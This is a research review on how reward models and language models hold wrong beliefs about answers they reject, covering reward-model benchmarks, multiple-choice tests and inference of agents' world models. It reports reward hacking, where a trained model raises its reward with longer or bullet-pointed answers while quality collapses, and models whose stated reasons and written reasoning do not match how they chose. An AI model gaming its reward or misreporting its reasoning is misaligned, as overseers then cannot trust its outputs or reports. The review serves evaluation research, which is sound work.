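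An answer that the reward model scores too highly can stay rare for a long time. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong scores have a negligible effect on training if the answers that receive them are improbable enough at the start, even if every answer contributes to each update. But the maximum starting probability for which this holds shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Answers in a real network also share features, so training that favours one answer can make similar ones more common.

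Once an overscored answer becomes common, people can mark it as worse than other answers and retrain the reward model. An underscored answer gets no such correction because people don't see it, just as the delivery agent never learns about road B. Shang and colleagues classify errors about answers that score below the initial average as generally harmless, unless the answer is actually the best one.

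If a reward model scores the second-best answer too low, the error is inert, at least until something rules out the best answer, such as a new limit on length. Scoring the best answer too low is not inert, because correcting the error could change what the language model learns to say. But this error is just as well hidden, because scores rise and answers improve during training, and no one sees the answer that would have been better still.

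Scoring an answer too low sometimes even helps training. Shang and colleagues prove that if a mediocre answer is common at the start, it can gain so much probability that training stalls for an arbitrarily long time. Scoring that answer too low steers the language model towards a better one.

Correcting the score of a good answer may not be enough to get a language model to produce it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model that never produces a correct solution never gets a reward for one, and recommends training the model on worked examples first. To find the wrong scores, Zhu and colleagues suggest asking raters to compare the pairs of answers whose differences the existing data cover least. This could expose an answer that was scored too low, but only if someone includes it among the candidates.

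### Scoring every one-word answer

When answers are very short, a tester can check every one instead of a sample. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every possible answer one *token* long. Tokens are the words and word fragments from which a language model builds its text. There were about 128,000 such answers for some models and 256,000 for others.

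The top results were mostly unsurprising. A model with 2 billion parameters ranked "LOVE" first, and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. The lowest-ranked results were stranger, consisting mainly of slurs and words for violence in the smaller model and fragments of computer code in the larger one. Both models also gave very low scores to terms for minority groups, and the larger one ranked "homosexuals" second from last.

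These low rankings would not show up in the answers of a chatbot trained on either model. It would say "love" or "freedom" whether the term for a minority ranked second from last or in the middle. The low score could matter when the term is the correct answer to a question, but Christian and colleagues did not test this. They found that "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring short answers for both the greatest thing ever and the *worst* thing ever, which suggests that the model penalises the word whatever the question. They suspect that identity terms appear too often in the rejected answers of training data meant to make models harmless.

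Christian and colleagues also compared the reward models with a website where people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. They measured agreement with *Kendall's τ*, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, we can convert it into the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order:

| Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
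|---|---|---|
| Two reward models (average) | 0.55 | 78% |
| A reward model and people (average) | 0.29 | 65% |
| The same, for people's top 100 items | 0.19 | 60% |
| The same, for people's bottom 100 items | 0.08 | 54% |

The reward models ordered the items that people ranked lowest only slightly better than chance. That fits the idea that reward models are least accurate about options they would reject anyway, but the evidence is fairly weak. The website's users are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and their ranking of the worst items may be unreliable. Some gaps are too large for these problems to explain. For example, people ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of some 7,500 items, while the reward models' average rank was 6,591st.

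Scoring every possible answer becomes impractical as answers get longer. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token answers and 2 quadrillion three-token ones. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. One of the highest-scoring answers it found to "What is the worst thing ever?" was a jumble that ended "This famous response WINS!" A rater probably wouldn't prefer this to a sensible answer, and ordinary comparisons probably wouldn't include it. The search is good at finding overscored answers. It can also find answers with very low scores, but a person still has to notice that one of them deserved a higher score.

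### Do benchmarks predict the quality of the trained model?

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark, which measures how often it ranks answers correctly in a fixed set of comparisons. If unseen answers cause most of the problems, this score should predict results well when the reward model only picks from a few ordinary answers, and less well when a language model is trained against it. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly fits this.

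Malik and colleagues tested both uses. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling on maths, coding and other tasks. This is a strong correlation, but sampling only 16 answers will seldom reveal a rare error. An error that affects one answer in 1,000 would change the choice in only 1.6 per cent of cases.

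Malik and colleagues then trained language models with 17 of the reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to give poor results, but those that scored from about 50 to 68 per cent led to similarly good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave poor results because they were built from a different base model than the language model being trained. Results also suffered when the reward model and the language model were trained on different sets of prompts. In both cases, the reward model probably had to score answers unlike those it had learned from. The researchers conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for successful training but not sufficient.

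*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training models to reason, likewise found that a reward model with a better score on the original RewardBench did not necessarily produce a better language model. The reward model's resistance to *reward hacking*, in which the language model raises its reward without improving its answers, mattered more. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise rewards by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

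Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, provide the clearest example of two reward models that look alike on benchmarks and behave differently in training. Both models explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers used each of them to train the same language model, Qwen3-8B:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
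| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts with a wrong explanation (HelpSteer3) | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Quality of the language model during training | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The scores from both reward models rose steadily throughout, so a developer who watched only the scores would have missed the collapse.

Lai and colleagues think wrong explanations are to blame. In one of their examples, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a cold one, but only because the sympathetic answer has bullet points. A reward model that really judges this way would also score a cold answer too highly if it had bullet points. The comparison doesn't include that answer, but a language model can discover it during training. Being right for a bad reason can thus produce false beliefs about untried options, as with the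 delivery agent that believes in a tunnel.

Two reward models are too few to establish the cause, especially as they differ in size and training. A model's written explanation also may not be the real basis for its verdict. But Lai and colleagues then trained reward models from the same starting point, with and without a reward for correct explanations. The 14-billion-parameter versions had similar accuracy on HelpSteer3, at 76.3 and 75.5 per cent, but 29.2 per cent of correct verdicts had a wrong explanation with the extra reward, compared with 46.9 per cent without it. Language models trained with the improved reward models did consistently better.

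Other researchers are trying to build benchmarks that predict training results more directly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge answers by an individual user's preferences, reports a higher correlation with both best-of-n and training results than other benchmarks have. Shang and colleagues instead adjust ranking accuracy according to how much each mistake would affect the particular language model being trained. The adjusted measures usually predict training results better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation is still weak in some of their experiments. These measures also depend on the starting policy, so a developer would have to recalculate them for every language model that uses the reward model.

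## What do language models believe about the answers they reject?

A reward model gives every answer a score that a tester can look up, but a language model taking a multiple-choice test normally outputs only the letter of the answer it picks. If that answer is right, the tester still doesn't know how the model ranked the others, or whether it also believes one of them.

A question in the Spanish exam for medical residents describes a former smoker with lung disease whose fingertips have recently swollen, a sign called clubbing, and asks for the most likely cause. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika et al., 2026) reports that MedGemma-27B, a language model tuned for medicine, correctly chose lung cancer. But it rejected pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, on the grounds that fibrosis "is not usually associated with digital clubbing". Fibrosis is a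 classic cause of clubbing. The mistake doesn't lower the model's score, because cancer is still the best answer. If the model believes what it wrote, though, it could miss fibrosis in another patient.

Researchers have three main ways to test what a model believes about the options it rejects. They can ask the model which options are wrong and why, replace the correct option with "none of the other answers", or offer only wrong options.

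A tester who can see the probabilities a model gives to each option learns a little more than one who sees only its pick. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, estimated the ability of 189 language models from 31,554 questions. Accounting for which wrong option a model favoured roughly doubled the information each question gave about its ability. But a low probability doesn't show that a model thinks an option is false. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested three models built to spread probability over a list of choices. When several choices were correct, the models concentrated probability on one, and they gave different probabilities to identical copies of the same correct choice.

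### Asking which answers are wrong

Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, asked GPT-3.5 and two families of open models to name the wrong answer to a question. They took 500 questions from each of four tests of common sense and science, and cut each down to two options. On every test, every model was less accurate at naming the wrong answer than the right one, and some of the smaller models did worse than chance.

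This can't be evidence of false beliefs about wrong answers, because with only two options, a model that ranks A above B should name A as right and B as wrong, whatever it believes about either. On one set of science questions, GPT-3.5's choice of the right answer was consistent with its choice of the wrong answer only 72 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent when it was asked for the right answer twice. The models seem to have had trouble with the task of picking a wrong answer. Balepur and colleagues read the explanations behind some of the failures and found many that argued that an option was *correct*. They suspect that training text explains right answers far more often than wrong ones. The gap was smaller for larger models.

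A model's stated reasons are better evidence of its beliefs than its choice of answer alone. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues had four open models answer 108 exam questions and give a one-sentence reason for accepting or rejecting each option. Another language model then compared these reasons with physicians' written explanations.

| Model | Correct answers graded | Share with an unsound reason for rejecting an option |
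|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60 | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79 | 19% |
| MedGemma-27B | 72 | 15% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 67 | 13% |

The three larger models would have ranked among roughly the first 600 to 3,000 candidates in the real exam, so a model can score well even when its reasons are unsound. The models were about as confident in answers with unsound reasons as in those with sound ones, so a tester couldn't use low confidence to find the mistakes.

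The percentages probably overstate the number of false beliefs. The grading model counted vague or irrelevant reasons as unsound, as well as false ones. It also misread some reasons for rejecting negatively worded options, and no physician checked its work. Asking for reasons also changed the answers. Gemma-3-27B got 77 per cent of these questions right when it gave only a letter, but 62 per cent when it had to explain every option. Its explanations may therefore not apply to the letter-only answers that produced its exam score.

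A simple control would be to ask the model in a new conversation whether pulmonary fibrosis can cause clubbing. If it answers yes, it probably made up the reason to fit its original answer. If it answers no, and still does when the question is reworded, the case for a false belief is much stronger.

### Replacing the correct answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions and kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. All six models did worse on the new versions, even though they could write out their reasoning first. DeepSeek-R1 fell the least, from 63 correct answers to 57, and Llama-3.3-70B fell the most, from 55 to 29.

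A model would make this kind of mistake if it believed one of the remaining options was correct, if it rarely picked "none of the other answers", or if it had memorised the original answer and couldn't find it. Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops in accuracy as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning, but their experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

There is good evidence that some models avoid the new option. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) introduced this kind of replacement as a general test and applied it to over 13,000 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 66 per cent to 9 per cent, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing at random among four options. The researchers point out that such options are common in real exams but seldom correct, so models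 may have learned not to choose them.

The wording of a "none of the above" option can matter too. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), GPT-3.5 answered school maths problems with five options, the last of which was always correct. It scored 17 per cent when that option read "Something else" and 32 per cent when it read "None of the above". The model's beliefs about the four listed numbers presumably didn't change with the label. But with 11 options, the wording made almost no difference.

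*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested whether an extra option distracts models even when the correct answer is still there. It added "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions, and the accuracy of its three models barely changed. So the extra option alone probably doesn't explain the large drops.

To check for memorisation, Sánchez Salido and colleagues repeated their test on about 950 university entrance questions that had never been public. On average, models lost 57 per cent of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50 per cent on the private questions. The two exams differ in other ways, but the small gap suggests that memorising specific questions explains only a small part of the drop.

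### Offering only wrong answers

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, that's not an option*, went further and gave models only wrong answers, with no "none of the above" to choose. One question asked for 0 + 0 and offered 1 and 4. A model passed if it pointed out the problem or gave the right answer anyway. The researchers used addition problems, 400 MMLU questions and 200 medical questions. These are some of the results for addition:

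| Model | Correct, when one option was right | Passed, with a warning that the answer might be missing | Passed, with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 65% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, before instruction training | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, after training on human preferences | 89% | 53% | 16% |

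Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly did not believe that 0 + 0 is 1 or 4, because it rejected both answers after a one-sentence warning. Without the warning, it followed the instruction to reply with a letter. When Góral and colleagues replaced the numbers with random nouns such as "chair" and "apple", GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one, which confirmed that replying with a letter was a habit.

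Results from the Qwen models suggest that training a model to be helpful can create the habit, but it doesn't always. One DeepSeek maths model passed 92 per cent of the unwarned questions before such training, 12 per cent after training to follow instructions, and 100 per cent after further training on preferences.

Nonsense options are a good control because hardly any model could believe they are correct. If a model picks "chair" as readily as a plausible wrong number, choosing the number is not evidence that it believes the number is correct. If it rejects the nonsense options but accepts the number, it might believe the number is correct. Shuffling the options would still be a useful check, since a model with a false belief should keep choosing the same answer wherever it appears in the list.

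### Do newer models still choose wrong answers?

Language models do choose wrong answers when they could abstain, though the best ones do so much less often. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct answer from 1,118 maths questions that originally had ten options. The prompt told models to abstain if no option was valid. Models lost one point for a wrong choice and none for abstaining.

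For each model, Kim and Jung looked separately at the questions it had answered correctly every time when the right option was present. Without this control, a wrong choice might only mean that the model never knew the answer.

| Model | Accuracy with the correct option present | Wrong choices after its removal, on reliably solved questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 19.4% |
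| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 45.5% |

These models still tended to choose an option. When the prompt mentioned the penalty but didn't say that all the options might be wrong, Gemini 3.0 Flash made a wrong choice on 31 per cent of its reliably solved questions, over three times as many as with the full instruction. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points had almost no effect.

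The errors that remain are harder to interpret. A model that can't find its own answer in the list may decide it made a mistake and change its working to reach one of the listed numbers. Kim and Jung's checks may also have missed a few acceptable answers among the remaining options. GPT-5-mini did much worse on 340 questions from a range of subjects, choosing a wrong option on 42 per cent of those it had reliably solved. False beliefs about the options could be more common outside maths, but these questions also had fewer options, so the comparison is only suggestive.

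Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, varied how a model could decline to answer. They took five reading questions about the same passage, put all 20 options into one list, and asked the model to match each question to its answer. They then deleted two of the correct answers and allowed the model to reply "none". Gemini 3.8 Flash gave an answer to 17 per cent of the questions that no longer had one, and Qwen3-32B to 99 per cent. When they asked the same questions one at a time and listed "none of these" as an option, the figures fell to 10 and 52 per cent. The separate questions also had fewer tempting options, so the visible "none of these" may not explain the whole drop. The change also led Qwen3-32B to decline 11 per cent of the questions that did have an answer, up from zero.

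The combined list is also a useful test when no options are deleted. A model may score well on an ordinary question by ruling out three weak options, without recognising the right answer. With 20 options, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell only from 95.5 to 92.3 per cent, while that of Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, fell from 70.4 to 46.7 per cent. To check that the length of the list didn't cause the drop, Eltahir and colleagues filled it with answers to unrelated questions. All 11 text models then scored at least as well as on the ordinary questions. The weaker models' mistakes therefore come from plausible wrong answers, some of which were not among the original question's options.

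Asking for the answer without options is a stricter control than Kim and Jung's. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) used this control on five small open models. In one multiple-choice version, the models chose the right option only 52 per cent of the time, even on questions they had answered correctly without options. The paper attributes these errors to a preference for well-known names. When "None of the above" was correct, Qwen2.5-7B chose it 3 per cent of the time and a well-known name 68 per cent of the time.

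In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rewrite a question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, and then to answer the new version. A model could answer the original question correctly, rewrite it successfully, and then fail to choose "none of the above". A settled belief in one of the other options would not easily explain this, since the model had just written a question in which all of them were wrong.

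### Judging each answer separately

To avoid a model's habit of picking something, a tester can ask it to judge each option separately as true or false. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, using questions that the model had answered correctly in every possible order of the options. On the MMLU questions, GPT-4o accepted 95 per cent of the correct options but rejected only 73 per cent of the wrong ones. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 97 and 42 per cent.

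These models called many wrong answers true on questions where they had never picked a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model may choose the *least incorrect* option while regarding several as correct to some degree. This fits an inert false belief better than the previous experiments' results do, because the model calls a specific wrong option true but consistently rejects it when choosing an answer.

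A yes from Llama 3 70B still isn't conclusive, because the model might just tend to say yes. If so, it would also agree that the same option is *wrong*, so asking both questions would expose this. Some options, such as fibrosis in the question about clubbing, are true but not the best answer, so accepting one isn't always a mistake. Yes-or-no questions can also reduce accuracy. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* used them to find all the correct choices in a list, and accuracy fell in eight of nine combinations of model and test.

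The most convincing evidence would be agreement between methods. A model might pick the same wrong option whenever the right one is missing, whatever the order of the options, and refuse to pick nonsense. It might also call the option true when asked directly, deny that it is false, and rely on it when answering another question. If a model did all of this, habit would be an unlikely explanation. None of these experiments combines all of these checks.

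### Does a model know why it rejected an option?

A model can also report its own reasons. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether such reports match what the model does. They gave four families of models choices between two drugs, two policies or two software products. Each option had a low, medium or high rating on each of four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model chose an option and named the attribute that mattered most.

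To find out which attribute really mattered, Freedman and Toni fitted a simple formula to each model's choices on 400 problems per theme:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here p is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is how many levels better A is than B on attribute f, and $\beta_f$ is the weight the model seems to give that attribute. The constant $\beta_0$ allows for a general preference for A or B.

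Suppose the weights are 2 for efficacy, 0.8 for safety and 0.5 for durability, and $\beta_0$ is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and durability, two levels worse on safety, and equal on adherence. The total is 2 + 0.5 − 1.6 = 0.9, so the model chooses A about 71 per cent of the time. Efficacy contributes most to that choice. If both drugs had the same efficacy, the probability would fall to 25 per cent, whereas equal durability would reduce it only to 60 per cent. An explanation that gave durability as the main reason for rejecting B would therefore be misleading.

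The formula predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices on problems not used for fitting, but the attribute a model named matched the one the formula identified only 61.0 per cent of the time. Some of the mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally. In that quarter of cases, the named attribute differed from the formula's 42 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent where one attribute was clearly ahead.

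Freedman and Toni also tested which account was better. In 314 cases where the model named a different attribute from the one the formula identified, they removed one attribute at a time from the description. Removing the formula's attribute changed the model's choice in 59 per cent of cases, while removing the one the model had named changed it in 36 per cent. The formula was usually the better guide, but the reports were still useful, since models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging.

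The prompt listed all the ratings, so these models did not need to form beliefs about facts. The experiment shows that a model can misreport how it compared two options. If a model says it rejected drug B because B was unsafe, a tester might expect it to switch to a safer version of B. The model might still reject that version, even if it was right that B was unsafe.

### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

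Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and often include reasons for rejecting the alternatives. Reading this reasoning would be an easy way to find false beliefs about rejected answers if it reflected how the model reached its decision. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested part of that assumption in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* by checking when a model settles on its answer.

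Researchers used the *logit lens*, which applies the last step of a language model's calculation to its activity at an earlier layer to show which word is most likely at that point. After each step of written reasoning, they checked whether this method gave the correct answer a probability above 30 per cent, and whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. Across nine open models and seven reasoning tests, the two checks agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps. Agreement ranged from 4 per cent for one model on a planning task to 92 per cent for another on exam questions.

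In 58 per cent of the mismatches that Li and colleagues detected, the model's internal answer had already settled and the model kept writing. When they replaced the text of such steps, accuracy hardly changed. So a model that writes three sentences about why B, C and D are wrong may have chosen A before writing any of them, and those sentences may not have influenced the choice.

A model's reasons for rejecting an answer can be true and sincere even if it writes them after making its decision. A doctor may recognise a disease at once and then explain accurately why it isn't one of the others. That doctor would also score badly on Li and colleagues' measure, which depends on when the answer is reached rather than how good the reasons are. The model's reasons may still express what it believes about the rejected answer, but a tester would have to check this another way, such as by asking about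 the same fact in a new conversation.

Li and colleagues tracked only the probability of the correct answer. Tracking the probability of each rejected answer too would show when the model ruled it out, but not what the model believed about that answer. To learn that, researchers would need a probe or an internal intervention aimed at the belief.

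## How much can be learned about an agent's beliefs by varying its situation?

A tester who suspects that the delivery agent is wrong about road B must find out both what the agent believes B is worth and what B is really worth. Watching the agent take road A for a thousand mornings reveals neither. In the exam experiments, the testers knew the correct answers because they had an answer key, but someone who runs an agent on real roads usually has no such key.

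The tester needs different evidence to learn what road B is worth and what the agent believes it is worth. If the tester forces the agent down B, the trip earns 6. This shows the road's value but not what the agent expected, which could have been 1 or 6. If the tester closes A, the agent takes C, so it must rate C at least as highly as B. But a tester who doesn't know B's value can't tell whether that rating is mistaken.

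### What a log can value

*Off-policy evaluation* is a set of methods for estimating how well a new policy would do from the records of an agent that followed a different one. The basic method reweights the records. Suppose the recorded agent took action a with probability β(a), and the new policy would take it with probability π(a). Over N recorded choices $a_i$ with rewards $r_i$, the estimated value of the new policy is

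$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(a_i)}{\beta(a_i)}\, r_i$$

For example, an agent might take B on 1 per cent of 10,000 mornings. To estimate the value of the policy "always take B", the tester multiplies each reward on B by 100, ignores the other trips and divides the total by 10,000. With exactly 100 trips on B, the result is their average reward, which should be close to 6. If the agent takes B only once, the estimate depends entirely on that morning's reward. If it never takes B, the weight would be 1/0 and there is no reward to multiply.

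The method therefore needs *coverage*, meaning that the recorded agent must have had some chance of taking every action that the new policy might take. If the agent always takes A, its log is the same whether B is worth 6 or B's bridge has collapsed, so even a better formula couldn't recover B's value from the log. The tester could assume that B resembles A, but the estimate would then come from that assumption.

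The random trips in an epsilon-greedy agent's log eventually reveal the true value of each road, but they don't reveal how the agent ranks B and C. If its developers have frozen its weights, the log may even contain evidence against a belief that the agent still holds.

### Two models that fit the same patients

Bellot and colleagues ask how well an observer can predict an agent's choices in a new environment from its behaviour in an old one. Their assumptions make this fairly easy. The agent picks whatever is best according to its own model, and the observer knows the agent's goal and has data on the results of every decision open to it. The agent is also grounded, meaning it is right about what each decision leads to in the old environment.

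Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Patients come in five hidden types, all equally common. Two of the types have blood pressure at level 1 and the other three at level 0. Treatment 1 works for more patients, so the AI gives it. A hospital then considers using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Two models of the patients make these predictions:

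| | Treatment 0 works for | Treatment 1 works for |
|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the existing data perfectly, including how often each blood pressure occurs with each result. The second drug changes nothing for the two types already at level 1, so the models make the same predictions for them. Their predictions differ for the other three types because nobody has seen those patients at level 1.

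In this example the first model is true, so an AI with the second model has an inert false belief. It makes the right choice for every patient today, but if it were given patients on the second drug, it would switch to treatment 0, which would work for 20 per cent of them, whereas treatment 1 would work for 80 per cent.

Unlike the delivery agent, which is wrong about what B is worth now, this AI is wrong only about what would happen under new conditions if it gave treatment 0, the one it rejects. Forcing it to give treatment 0 to today's patients would therefore not expose the error.

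### When can an observer rule an option out?

Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* after a shift if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because every model that fits the data makes some other decision better. An agent is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. With only two treatments to choose from, the two definitions are equivalent.

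To find out whether the medical AI is predictable, let Δ be the success rate that the AI expects from treatment 1 on the second drug, minus the rate it expects from treatment 0. Patients already at level 1 make up 40 per cent of the total. Among them treatment 1 works for everyone and treatment 0 for half, which adds 0.2 to Δ. The other 60 per cent could all do better on treatment 1 or all do better on treatment 0, so they add anything from −0.6 to 0.6. Therefore

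$$-0.4 \le \Delta \le 0.8$$

The worst-case gap is thus −0.4 for treatment 1 and −0.8 for treatment 0, because swapping the treatments reverses the signs of the range. The observer could rule out one treatment only if the worst case for the other were above zero, so neither can be ruled out here.

Their first theorem generalises this calculation. An observer can rule out a decision if and only if some alternative beats it even when the observer gives the alternative the lowest value the data allow and the decision the highest. Whether this is possible depends largely on how common the new conditions already were. Suppose 90 per cent of patients had been at level 1 from the start, and that treatment 1 had worked for two-thirds of them and treatment 0 for one-third. The known part of Δ would be 0.3 and the unknown part at worst −0.1, so the observer could be sure that the AI would keep giving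 treatment 1.

Bellot and colleagues also work out how the worst cases change when the observer knows less:

| What the observer knows | Worst case for treatment 1 | Worst case for treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything assumed so far | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's beliefs about present patients may be slightly off | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues a measure of health that usually agrees with the real one | −0.64 | −0.82 |
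| 90% of the new patients are at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure will change, but not what | −1 | −1 |

A gap of −1 is the lowest possible, so in the last row the AI's past behaviour is no help. This holds for any agent and any amount of data, which is a good reason to test an agent on particular shifts, such as a closed road or a second drug, instead of asking in general whether it will cope with change.

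Beliefs about actions the agent has never taken are even harder to infer. The theorem needs results for every decision, which, as Bellot and colleagues note, excludes an agent that has always behaved deterministically. They think the assumption may be reasonable for an agent that explored before settling into fixed behaviour. If the medical AI had never given treatment 0, its preference for treatment 1 would show only that it expects treatment 0 to work for at most 60 per cent of present patients. The same arithmetic then gives worst cases of −0.6 and −1.

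### Reading a belief from either-or goals

More can be learned about the beliefs of an agent that can do more than one task. In a conference summary of their paper, Bellot and colleagues list doing well at a varied set of goals as one of the conditions under which an agent must have learned a model of its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved this in *General agents contain world models* by showing how to extract the model from the agent's choices.

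Suppose one of the roads has a level crossing that is open on 30 per cent of arrivals, and a tester wants to know what chance the agent gives it. The tester sets a goal that the agent can reach in either of two ways:

- sound the horn, then drive to the crossing ten times and find it open *at most* k times
- flash the lights, then drive to the crossing ten times and find it open *more than* k times.

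The agent's first action commits it, so the tester can stop watching once it sounds the horn or flashes the lights. The chance of finding the crossing open at most two times out of ten is 38 per cent, so at k = 2 a competent agent flashes its lights. The chance of at most three is 65 per cent, so at k = 3 it sounds the horn. An agent that switches at k = 3 puts the chance of an open crossing near 30 per cent. An agent that thought the crossing was usually open would switch at a much higher k.

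More attempts give a sharper estimate. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals that the agent has to reach in order, and each attempt takes two: get to the crossing, then get the required result. Let δ be the agent's failure rate, which means that for every goal up to depth n its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability of some result and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

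$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when P is 0.5. When P is 0.01, the error is at most 0.021, about twice the probability itself. An agent could treat a 1 per cent risk of an accident as no risk, or as 3 per cent, and still meet the standard on every goal of that depth. Lowering the limit to 0.001 for such a risk would require the agent to be equally reliable on goals about 22,000 steps deep. A tester probably most wants the agent to be right about rare accidents, but competence at ordinary goals does little to guarantee that it is.

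The theorem also does not help with agents that only look one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even an optimal agent of this kind put no limit on any of the probabilities. Its choices show which action it prefers for each immediate result, but any choice would be optimal if every action had the same effects, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of P between 0 and 1. They can still reveal a ranking, as when the delivery agent takes C after A closes.

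### Recovering beliefs that are false

The theorem as stated covers agents that are mostly right. A tester can use it to recover the true probabilities because an agent that reaches so many goals can't be far wrong about them. A tester looking for mistakes needs a different version, which Richens and colleagues mention only briefly. If the agent does well as judged by its own model, whether or not that model is accurate, the tester can use the same questions to recover the model and then compare it with the world.

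Their experiments give some idea of how this would work. They built a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on random walks through it. Each agent learned a model from its walk and planned with it, but the recovery method saw only the agent's choices. This was the average error in the recovered probabilities:

| Steps in the training walk | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 600 |
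|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.031 |

For the agents with the shortest training, the error had already fallen to 0.155 at depth 200, and deeper goals barely reduced it further. This is probably because the method had by then recovered the agents' models quite precisely, and those models were wrong. If so, 0.155 measures the agents' false beliefs. Richens and colleagues don't report how closely the recovered models matched the ones inside the agents, which would have shown whether this explanation is right.

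All of these agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the method still worked on average. The method could do worse with an agent that has accurate beliefs but plans badly. Such an agent might sound the horn because it got the arithmetic of ten crossings wrong, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had a false belief about the crossing.

The original proof also assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always knows where it is. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions but gives a weaker guarantee. With the same depth of 51 and failure rate of 0.1, letting the agent choose at random raises the limit on the error from 0.105 to about 0.19 when P is 0.5. The failure rate must also be below a half, because an agent that tossed a coin between horn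 and lights would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices would provide no evidence about its beliefs.

The extension to agents that can't see their surroundings covers even an agent that sees the same thing everywhere. This is possible because the goals refer to where the agent really is, so it can reach one without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world at all. In the proof, the agent gets around by moving at random, which works when speed doesn't matter. The result might fail for an agent that has to reach its goals quickly.

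### Changing the goal or changing the world

Testing the medical AI on more goals, however many, would not reveal which of the two possible models it has. Both models give the same probability to every combination of treatment, blood pressure and result, so they also give the same chance of reaching any goal that a tester could build from these. Their predictions differ only when something *sets* the blood pressure. Richens and colleagues make the general point that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one.

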